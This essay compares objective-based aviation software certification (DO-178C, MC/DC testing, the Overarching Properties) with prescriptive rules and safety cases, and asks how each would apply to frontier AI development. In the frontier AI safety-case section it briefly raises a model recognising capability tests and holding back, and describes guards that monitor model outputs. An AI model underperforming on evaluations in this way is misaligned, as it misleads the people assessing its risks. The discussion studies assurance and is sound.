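# Objective-based standards and prescriptive checklists for AI development

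## How DO-178C works and how AI development differs

An objective-based safety standard sets out what a developer must show before approval and lets the developer choose how to show it. A prescriptive standard also names the tasks or techniques, and its simplest form is a checklist. Safety engineers have long argued over which works better. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) change their methods quickly and have no agreed set of safety tasks that a checklist could copy. These conditions seem to favor an objective-based standard, but it may not work for AI, since the best-known standard of this kind developed among a small number of experienced companies whose products change slowly.

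RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly publish the standard DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. EUROCAE numbers the same text ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and other authorities accept it as a way to show that the software in a civil aircraft meets the airworthiness rules. The series began in 1982. DO-178C, published in December 2011, replaced DO-178B from 1992, which much of the research literature still describes.

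### Objectives, activities and evidence

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, summarise the definitions on which DO-178C is based. An objective is a requirement that a project must meet to demonstrate compliance. An activity is a task that provides a means of meeting an objective. Evidence, called life cycle data in DO-178C, is what an activity produces, such as test results, review records and problem reports.

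One DO-178C objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for programmers to write code directly from them. One project might have a second engineer check every function against its requirement, while another might prove part of the code correct mathematically. In both projects, an assessor can judge from the records whether the objective holds.

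### Four kinds of requirement

Standards and regulations differ in how much choice they give developers about how to make a system safe. The table orders types of requirement from least choice to most and applies each to the same example, a computer that detects and puts out fires in an airliner's cargo hold.

| Kind of requirement | What the authority fixes | What the developer chooses | A rule for the fire computer |
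|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The activities or techniques | Little beyond staff and tools | Two engineers review every source file against a set list of questions |
| Objective-based | The objectives and the evidence | The activities | Show that the source code complies with its requirements, and keep the records |
| Safety case | A high-level goal, sometimes also the form of the argument | The detailed claims, the argument and the evidence | Show in a written argument that the computer is safe enough for this aircraft |
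| Outcome-based | A limit on what the finished system does | The whole process | The computer misses a fire less than once in a set number of flight hours |

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) treats all certification as scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies claims about its safety. On that view, a standard and a safety case differ mainly in who makes the argument and when. The committee behind a standard debates what evidence should be enough for a whole class of systems, then publishes the list of evidence, generally without the reasoning. A company that writes a safety case must set out the reasoning for its own system, which an assessor can then challenge. An outcome-based requirement needs a way to measure or estimate what the system does, but no argument about process.

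Real regimes mix these kinds. Aviation sets numerical limits on the failures of whole systems but uses objectives for the software inside them. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, British nuclear regulation requires licensees to produce safety cases and sets high-level goals for operators instead of prescribing methods. But its assessment principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards wherever a system's reliability depends significantly on software.

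Whether a standard counts as objective-based or prescriptive also depends on what it is compared with. Rushby calls the certification of aircraft software "a quintessential example" of the objective-based approach, while Richard Hawkins and colleagues, who compare DO-178 with safety cases, use it as their example of a prescriptive standard. They can both be right. DO-178C is more permissive than a checklist because a project can propose its own activities, but it is stricter than a safety case because a committee has already decided which objectives matter and what evidence to keep. A few of the objectives also come close to naming a technique. Rushby himself credits "its prescriptions" when he explains why the standard seems to work.

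### From hazard to software level

Aviation authorities certify software only as part of an aircraft or engine. The manufacturer therefore begins with the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management, and asks what would happen if each one failed. A function can fail by stopping, working incorrectly or acting unintentionally, and stopping is often the least serious of these.

The regulations sort failure conditions into five categories by their effects. A catastrophic condition would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins, or burdens the crew so much that they cannot reliably do their jobs. Major and minor conditions are progressively milder, and the last category has no effect on safety. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. For catastrophic conditions, the authorities' guidance gives a probability on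 the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an aid to engineering judgement.

Rushby reproduces a simple derivation of that number. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a fleet total of about 10⁷ hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for 100 in all. If none of these conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of no more than about 1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Production runs now reach the thousands and aircraft fly more hours than in this example, but the authorities have kept the figure.

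The software level, from A to E, depends on the worst failure condition that an error in the software could contribute to. Designers may be able to lower a component's level by limiting the harm it can do, either by isolating it so that its errors cannot spread or by adding a monitor that catches its failures.

### From level to objectives

Each level has a set of objectives, and a project must satisfy some of them "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it.

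| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Rate per flight hour for such a failure condition | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, development, verification, configuration management (control over versions and changes), quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Verification accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives by Dmitriev and colleagues' count. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. One is the test-coverage criterion worked through below, and the other concerns machine code that a compiler adds and that nobody can trace to the source code. The levels differ more in independence, which applies to 30 objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B.

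The number of objectives drops steeply at Level D. A Level D project doesn't have to show that it has developed low-level requirements or source code, and most of the objectives for checking them no longer apply. The assessor checks whether the software meets its high-level requirements and is much less concerned with how it works internally.

The rates in the table apply to failure conditions of aircraft systems. The objectives in DO-178C concern correctness and have no failure rates, and a higher level requires more of them. Rushby finds it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should justify a claim of rarer failure. He favours an explanation he credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, in which the work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Assessors can then be more confident of perfection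 at Level A than at Level B without measuring a failure rate for either. Rushby adds that the question has received little attention, so the link between the objectives and the safety target rests more on experience than on a worked-out theory.

### Plans, approval and review

Once the software level is set, the project writes five plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. It also writes its own standards for requirements, design and code. The applicant submits the plan for software aspects of certification to the authority, stating the software level, describing the process and flagging anything unusual. Under EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the applicant should plan and carry out activities that satisfy every objective for the level, and give the agency any other supporting data it requests.

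DO-178C has separate supplements for specific techniques. DO-331 covers model-based development, DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, and DO-333 covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for projects that use the technique. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee chose this arrangement to keep the core text independent of any technology, and that later committees could in principle add supplements without changing the core text.

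A team largely loses its freedom to choose activities once the authority accepts its plans. One quality assurance objective is to obtain assurance that the project's processes comply with its approved plans and, above Level D, with its standards. A team that promised independent review of every module but skipped some has therefore failed an objective, even if the code is faultless. Assessors also check the transition criteria set in the plans, which are the conditions for moving from one stage of work to the next.

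Throughout the project, engineers maintain traces in both directions between requirements, code and tests. An assessor can start from any requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement it serves. Reviews happen at set stages, normally after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. In the United States, designated engineering representatives do much of this oversight. The FAA authorises these experts to act for it, but the manufacturers usually employ them.

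A company may also choose not to use DO-178C. The EASA document describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. An alternative has to ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and the agency approves it product by product.

### One objective worked through

Level A projects must show that their tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where a program chooses between branches, and it may combine several conditions, each true or false. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), the main requirement is that the tests show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. The tests must also make every condition and every decision come out both true and false at least once, and use every entry and exit point of the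 program.

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, contains a suitable case. A function starts an abort if the vehicle is off course, or if someone has commanded an abort and the command is valid. Let A stand for "abort commanded", B for "command valid" and C for "off course". The decision is then (A and B) or C. Three conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations, of which four suffice for MC/DC:

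| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

- **A:** TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes.
- **B:** TTF and TFF differ only in B, and the outcome changes.
- **C:** TFF and TFT differ only in C, and the outcome changes.

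Level B requires a weaker measure, decision coverage, which only requires the whole decision to come out true once and false once. The tests TTF and TFF would achieve that, but code that left out condition C would still pass both.

MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce counts from five Level A avionics units, where most of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions have a single condition and the difference hardly matters. But two expressions have 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

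DO-178C sets this objective but lets each project decide how to meet it. Engineers can write the tests by hand or generate them with a tool. Pothon notes that they can measure coverage on the source code, the object code or the final executable, and that the new definition officially permits "masking" MC/DC, a variant in which other conditions may change between two tests as long as they do not influence the outcome. However, the tests must always come from the requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure of testing and not a method of testing. When the tests miss some code, the engineers must find out why, and any test they add must also check a requirement, because a test copied from the code's own behaviour could not show whether that behaviour is correct.

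The project's choice of tests can determine whether it finds an error. Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C). Being off course would then trigger an abort only if someone had also commanded one. All four tests in the table would still pass, and they achieve MC/DC on the faulty code too. Replacing TFT with FTT also meets the objective, because FTF and FTT isolate C, and the new test exposes the error. A tester who works from the requirement "abort if off course" and tries it with no command given would find the error whichever set the project used.

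Rushby sees more than one purpose behind the MC/DC objective. The obvious one is thorough testing. The objective also forces a project to write detailed requirements, because tests that come from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. And it exposes code that no requirement explains. A substitute for MC/DC that matched only its thoroughness would lose the other benefits, perhaps without anyone noticing, because DO-178B did not record what most of its objectives were for. The DO-178C committee did write a rationale for every objective, in a companion volume, DO-248C, but Pothon reports that it came too late to help settle the committee's own debates.

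### The "base set" of activities

DO-178C includes activities that a newcomer could work from, so the statement, common in introductions, that it has no "base set" of activities is wrong if taken literally. The EASA document describes the guidance as containing objectives, activities that provide a means of satisfying them, and descriptions of the evidence. According to Pothon, the activities have a long and successful record in practice, but the industry had often read DO-178B as just a collection of objectives and given the activities little thought. The revision committee responded by adding references to the relevant activities beside each objective in the tables.

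Sources differ on how binding these activities are. Pothon describes them as proposals and says an applicant may choose others as long as the evidence shows that the objectives are met. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, is stricter. It directs them to check that a project's plans include all the listed activities, and it requires a documented request for FAA approval of any alternative. Although the guide says it is not policy, it suggests that only applicants who depart from the list should expect to explain why.

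DO-178C does not provide a ready-made process. Each project has to decide the order of the work, who does it, which tools and review forms to use, and when one stage is complete enough for the next to start. Dmitriev and colleagues mention waterfall, agile and model-based development as established ways to organise the work, and DO-178C allows all three. A company new to the standard has to design much of its process before it writes any software, which helps explain the market for DO-178 training and consulting.

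DO-178C lists a base set of activities, though it does not prescribe a base process. An FAA engineer who meets an unfamiliar method can therefore ask which listed activity it replaces and whether it achieves as much. Without the list, the engineer would have to judge each method from scratch. Assessors applying the same model to frontier AI would mostly have to do this, because they lack such a list.

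### How a frontier model is made

Frontier developers build their models in broadly similar steps, although the details vary between companies and models. In the first step, pretraining, the developer gathers and filters a vast body of text, code and often images, then trains a neural network to predict the next piece of each sequence. Training adjusts the network's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. The resulting system has broad knowledge and skill that nobody specified item by item.

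DO-178C depends on tracing code to requirements, and AI development loses this traceability as early as pretraining. An avionics programmer writes a line of code to implement a requirement and can point to both. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace a trained network's weights to particular functions, because a learning algorithm sets the weights and people generally cannot read them. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, but there is no accepted rule for how much to remove or for confirming that the model has not acquired the dangerous ability from what remains.

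Post-training then turns the raw model into a product. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that people or other models rate highly, or that solve problems with checkable solutions. Much of the work on safe behaviour happens at this stage. If the company has a written description of the behaviour it wants, that is the closest thing to a set of requirements. Such descriptions rely on words like "helpful" and "harmful", which take judgement to apply to a new case, so a tester cannot derive a complete set of test cases from them as one can from the condition (A and B) or C.

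Before release, and usually during training as well, the developer's staff and outside testers measure the model's abilities, including dangerous ones such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. These tests are informative, but AI developers have not agreed on how to tell when they have tested enough. Avionics engineers use coverage measures such as MC/DC to help judge this. MC/DC is almost useless for a neural network, which has very few branches to cover because its behaviour lies in the weights. If the tests do not reveal a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may not have found the prompt that brings it out.

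Finally, in deployment, the company puts the model into its products and gives other businesses access, typically with input and output filters and some monitoring for misuse. For parts of this work, such as access control and incident response, developers can borrow established practices from computer security. The hazard assessment is harder to borrow. An aircraft manufacturer knows that a given program controls the fuel pumps and can work out what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model may help with homework in one conversation and operate a company's software in another. Its developer does not know all the uses in advance, so it cannot derive a level from a single function. Frontier developers instead grade their models mainly by dangerous capability, each under its own safety framework.

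The steps in AI development also change quickly. Rushby puts the interval between aircraft generations at 10 or 20 years, which gives a standards committee time to catch up. The committee that produced DO-178C received its mandate in December 2004 and took seven years to finish, even though it was explicitly instructed to keep the existing approach. Over a similar period, frontier developers have replaced their models many times and changed how they train and test them. A committee listing the accepted activities for each step would risk describing methods that the leading companies had already dropped.

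## The case for leaving the method to the developer

People who would leave the method to the developer think a standard should specify only what the developer must show. They argue that fixed methods go stale, that the developer knows the system best, and that writing out an argument exposes gaps that a completed checklist can hide. Even in aviation, where methods change slowly, a list of accepted activities can hinder the use of a better method. A notice for a joint EASA and FAA webinar, EU Agenda's *Webinar on SW&AEH EASA-FAA Task Force Abstraction Layer* (2024), acknowledges that the current guidance is so comprehensive and so specific to aviation that it "may present a barrier to the adoption of new technologies".

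To show how a method can become outdated, Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, imagine a small, partly autonomous aircraft that might inspect pipelines or search for missing people. One of its subsystems uses machine learning to choose manoeuvres that avoid mid-air collisions. Designers have more commonly used a lookup table for this, and requirements-based tests and MC/DC are much less meaningful for machine learning. A team that had to follow DO-178C's activities exactly could put a lot of work into them and learn little about whether the aircraft would avoid a collision.

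The developer's knowledge matters because two products at the same software level can be dangerous in different ways. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, cite a study that based its argument on the particular risks of QGen, an automatic code generator, instead of working through the checklists in DO-330, the standard for software tools. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, claim more generally that safety cases encourage developers to carry out only the activities that reduce risk, though they admit that this does not always happen in practice.

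This part of the case is weaker for frontier AI, whose developers cannot fully explain their models or foresee every use, as Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The developer still knows more than a committee would about the training data, the tests and the safeguards. But the businesses that build products on the model have some of the knowledge that a safety argument needs.

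Daw and Holloway also describe a project in which the argument exposed a gap. Engineers had built a neural network to monitor the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. They could show that the monitor would do no harm, but they could not fully show that its specification was right or that the monitor met it, because of doubts about how well their data represented real conditions. The same team could still have ticked a checklist item for reviewing the data.

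### The Overarching Properties

The battery study used the Overarching Properties, an attempt to reduce approval to three properties that a product must have. The FAA started the work in December 2015 with a workshop where invited experts from industry and government set out to condense the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems into a few "meta-objectives". *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the version the working group finished in April 2019.

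| Property | What must be true | What the applicant must argue |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The written description accurately captures everything the product needs to do or avoid |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | The product does what the description requires in all known conditions, normal and abnormal |
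| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | Nothing extra in the product undermines the safety assessment |

The desired behaviour is whatever the stakeholders need from the product, including what the regulations and the safety assessment require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs, which in most projects would be a set of requirements. The working group avoided the word "requirements" because people tend to skip the definition of a word they think they know.

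The cargo-hold fire computer can fail each property separately. If the crew need a warning within one minute and nobody wrote that down, the computer lacks Intent. If the requirement was written down but the warning takes two minutes, the computer lacks Correctness. Innocuity applies, for example, when the manufacturer reuses software from another aircraft and that software has a ground-test mode nobody asked for on this one. The manufacturer may leave the mode in, but has to show that it cannot discharge the extinguishers in flight.

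Holloway insists that the properties are not "in any meaningful sense similar" to the objectives in DO-178C. The properties concern the finished product, while most of DO-178C's objectives concern things a project produces along the way, such as plans, low-level requirements and test results. Under the properties, the applicant has to work out what intermediate evidence to show.

Applicants still have to define a process and follow it, keep every relevant document under version control, and set criteria for judging those documents. The more serious the possible failure, the stronger the demonstration of Intent must be. Holloway warns that leaving the evidence until the end of a project would almost certainly make the project finish much later. For a first attempt, he suggests the easy option of proposing compliance with an existing document, such as DO-178C, as the process for achieving the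 properties.

Nobody has proved that the three properties are enough, and Holloway calls their sufficiency an assumption. Since 2016 supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 no one had done so. Holloway adds that nobody has proved the sufficiency of the current approach in the abstract either. That is fair, but the properties have no record comparable to the current approach's decades of safe flying.

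### Arguing for a property

Wasson and Holloway use their collision-avoidance subsystem to show how an applicant would begin. The conclusion "the subsystem possesses Intent" rests on two premises, that the written description is correct with respect to the desired behaviour and that it is complete. The conclusion that the subsystem possesses Correctness also rests on two premises, that the implementation is correct with respect to the description and that the description accounts for the foreseeable operating conditions. In both cases, the definition of the property links the premises to the conclusion.

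These opening steps would be the same for any product. The harder part is supporting each premise with its own argument, until the applicant reaches something the assessor already accepts. For a learned system, showing that the implementation is correct could take most of the effort. The assessor then checks whether the argument is properly formed, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether together they justify as much confidence as the decision needs.

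During 2017 and 2018, the working group sought a more mechanical approach and tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, or whether a company's process would ensure them. A European research project tried both kinds of criteria in case studies and found deficiencies in each, so the group turned to written arguments. Supporters can take this as evidence that no general list captures what a good justification needs. But dropping the criteria also left assessors without an agreed way to judge a justification, and Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether judging arguments would work in practice.

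### Misconceptions about the properties

Daw and Holloway try to correct five misconceptions about the properties: that they introduce fundamentally new concepts, are too abstract to be practical, apply only to aviation, are compatible with checklist-based compliance, and are the same as system properties such as robustness.

The worry about new concepts is the easiest to answer, because nearly all safety standards already aim for products that have a proper specification, meet it and do nothing else harmful. Daw and Holloway find only four aviation-specific items in the official description, and match these three properties to existing standards for cars, railways and medical devices.

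Daw and Holloway answer the criticism that the properties are too abstract with 14 case studies: six on conventional aircraft software, three on software tools and five on AI. The AI studies include a vision system that guides landings and a neural network that imitates a validated collision-avoidance table. The studies show that engineers can organise an argument around the properties. They are weaker evidence that an authority would approve a product on that basis, because Daw and Holloway report no resulting approvals. In one study, on a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area, the researchers wrote the argument retrospectively.

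People confuse the Overarching Properties with system properties mostly in machine learning, where they try to map each one to a quality such as robustness or explainability. Daw and Holloway show that robustness doesn't belong to any single Overarching Property. Under Intent, the applicant states how robust the system must be. Under Correctness, the applicant tests that robustness and explains why the tests are enough. Because the possible inputs are often unlimited, Innocuity also requires the applicant to explain how the system stays safe when an input is unlike any in the tests.

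The misconception about checklists matters most for AI. Daw and Holloway use "checklist" for any method in which an applicant meets goals that others have set in advance. DO-178C is a checklist by that definition, even though it lets the developer choose the activities. They think such methods work well where the technology is stable and the profession agrees on both the objectives and how to meet them.

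They doubt that it can work for emerging technologies, where no such agreement exists. For these technologies, the applicant has to propose and justify both the objectives and the activities. This goes much further than DO-178C. An AI standard modeled on DO-178C would let developers choose their methods, but a committee would first have to settle the objectives. Under the Overarching Properties, the committee would settle only three very general objectives, and much of its work would pass to each developer and to the officials who judge that developer's argument.

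### How far regulators have accepted the properties

The FAA has paid for much of this work but does not appear to have formally adopted the result. Holloway reports that reactions to the first public presentation, in September 2016, ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". Patmos Engineering, a consultancy, reports in *Overarching Properties* that the concerns were mainly about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save any money. It also reports that the FAA then aimed to publish the properties as a means of compliance similar to DO-178C. However, Holloway's 2019 document carries a notice that it is not official guidance. He describes the properties as an additional path that would leave DO-178C in place for anyone who prefers it.

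The FAA and EASA have developed a more cautious approach. In June 2019 they set up a joint task force, which extracted the key concepts from DO-178C, its counterpart for electronic hardware, and related guidance, and turned them into twenty criteria called the Abstraction Layer. EASA presents the criteria as a "bridging tool" for judging standards from other industries. The task force first tried them on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety.

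EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) describes how another standard could gain recognition. Industry bodies nominate a published standard, and a working group compares it with the criteria and lists the gaps. Companies then try the standard in use cases or pilot projects and find ways to fill the gaps. The authorities would write joint guidance accepting the standard only after enough projects have succeeded.

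The task force does not expect the authorities to apply the twenty criteria to individual products, because that could lead to inconsistent assessments. People had raised a similar concern about the Overarching Properties. A company can still propose its own alternative to DO-178C for a single product, but the general process that regulators have set up relies on published standards. That process offers little to developers whose methods are too new to appear in a standard, the same developers the properties were meant to help.

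### How a safety case works

The arguments that Wasson and Holloway describe form the core of a safety case, although the two writers avoid that term because people use it inconsistently for larger packages of documents. A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test reports, and an argument that explains why the evidence justifies the claim.

The top claim for the fire computer might be that it is safe enough for a particular airliner. The manufacturer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the computer detects a fire in time and never releases the extinguishers without cause. The evidence for timely detection might come from smoke tests in a mock cargo hold. An assessor can then ask whether smoke spreads the same way through a hold full of luggage. If a checklist required only a smoke test, the manufacturer could meet it without answering that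 question.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. In most steps of the argument, the smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one, so splitting the claim that the fire computer is safe into two would be valid only with a third claim that no other hazards exist. The writer must also record "defeaters", or specific reasons for doubt, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A finished case should include judgements of how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are, where 95% confidence means they should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

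Assessors using Assurance 2.0 are similarly suspicious of evidence. They ask how much a result adds to their belief in a claim, and whether they might have seen the same result if the claim were false. They also separate what the engineers measured from what they want to conclude. For example, the measurement "We performed MC/DC testing and discovered no errors" supports the useful conclusion "We have no unreachable code" only with a theory of what MC/DC testing can reveal.

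A safety case can still mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. The company that writes the case usually wants approval and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Investigators found this failing in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. A committee that decides in advance what evidence is required has no particular product to defend.

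For this reason, some advocates of safety cases would keep standards as well. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York applied both approaches to the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and concluded that they complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard benefits from an argument that explains why the resulting evidence shows this particular system is safe. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, also thinks combining the two is sensible. He argues that people who rely only on compliance are trusting standards that disagree with one another, while some who rely on their own safety case ignore the experience that standards contain. Frontier AI developers have much less of that experience to draw on.

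### Safety cases for frontier AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, is among those who have proposed that frontier developers write safety cases. A simple hypothetical case shows what this would involve. Suppose a developer claims that its new model would not give unskilled attackers much more power to disrupt a hospital's computers. The claim could rest on four others:

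- The developer has identified the ways in which an unskilled attacker could use the model.
- The tests cover all of those uses.
- The model fails the tests even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed.
- A model that fails these tests would also be of little use to a real attacker.

The developer could support the first two claims with an analysis of past attacks and a review by security experts, though neither could prove that the list of uses is complete. Test results bear directly on the third claim. The evidence is weakest for the fourth, which is a prediction about attackers who may have more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt than the testers. A defeater for this claim might be that the model recognised the tests and held back.

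Bloomfield and Rushby identify this weakness in AI evaluation generally. They call for theories that would let assessors go "from something measured to something useful", as the theory behind MC/DC does for aircraft software. They say that without such theories, random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) deliver "very low confidence".

One of their examples shows what stronger evidence would look like. An engineer can answer the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb by saying that the core does not contain enough fissile material. This is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability sounds similar, but a physicist can calculate how much material a bomb needs and check how much is in the core, while an AI developer has to rely on its testers'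 failure to find the ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for a November 2024 conference on frontier safety frameworks held by the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They warn that people assuring AI systems could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the right ones, or fail to communicate their claims to the public. The first concern begins with hazard analysis. Engineers of critical systems do this analysis before they specify a design, but it is difficult for a general-purpose model because its uses are unknown.

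Frontier developers have concentrated on worst cases, such as malicious users and catastrophic harm. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody had explained the choice of cases, and that minor harms may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale. They recommend a full hazard analysis for a range of representative uses. This would produce firmer evidence about particular products, though it could not cover every use of a general-purpose model.

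They also doubt that developers can reach high levels of safety by doing more of what they already do. No one has personal experience of failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, and critical systems need different methods from everyday ones. In the frameworks they examined, they found only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, and problems were to be fixed by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer to surround the model with other safeguards. One is a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's outputs as it runs. Engineers can provide much stronger assurance for a guard than for the model, and the approach works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Another safeguard is a second system that a different team builds independently, although the developer cannot assume that the two will fail at different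 times.

Leaving the method open does not ensure developers will think for themselves, either. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies that have not yet written a safety framework to feel pressure to copy the existing ones instead of considering the issues themselves. The first few frameworks could then become an informal checklist, without the debate a standards committee would have held.

The speed of AI development creates a further difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers will need to update safety cases frequently as models and risks change, and they want software to take over more of the work. Daw and Holloway, however, think applicants and authorities must first learn by hand what counts as sufficient reasoning for a new technology, and should automate only once experience has confirmed it. A company that releases a new model every few months may have to replace each argument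 before anyone has had time to learn from it.

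## The case for prescribing activities

Supporters of prescription want a standard to name at least some of the activities a developer must carry out. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the choice with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but to check the goal, they have to judge whether the owner's measures, such as signs and hedges, would keep people back. The owner also has an incentive to say that they would.

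A fixed list also sets a minimum. Rushby grants that standards contain a community's accumulated experience and give a "solid 'floor'", so systems built to them are very likely to be safe enough. He includes objective-based standards in this, but the minimum is strongest where a company cannot substitute a weaker activity and argue that it is equivalent. An engineer can also tell an impatient manager that a required test is not negotiable. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) add in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give developers more certainty and cost regulators less to enforce.

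Knowing which activities are required is most useful at the start of a project. The Sizewell B nuclear power station was the first British reactor with a programmable primary protection system, and Westinghouse wrote about 100,000 lines of code for that system without a formal (mathematical) specification. The regulator then decided that the software needed formal verification. Between 1989 and 1993, a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the design documents into mathematics by hand and analysed the code, at a cost of £7 million. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, conclude that leaving verification so late is slow, difficult and expensive. If a rule had required formal verification from the start, Westinghouse could have written its specification in a suitable form.

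### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of safety cases most often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, calls it the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He attributes the loss to a purely technical failure, in which leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe.

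The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Enemy forces near the crash site had cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but the investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment. The review concluded that the fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even so, the design flaws that the review identified dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, as Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts, so the hazard was present long before anyone wrote a safety case for the aircraft.

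BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team produced that safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much work remained.

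Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. In *Piper 25*, a speech to the oil and gas industry published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he said the work had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". He also found bureaucratic length and other faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases.

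A simple ministry rule against accepting any safety case with unresolved hazards might have helped. A junior official could have enforced it by counting the unresolved hazards, and the companies would have had to finish the analysis or explain publicly why they had not.

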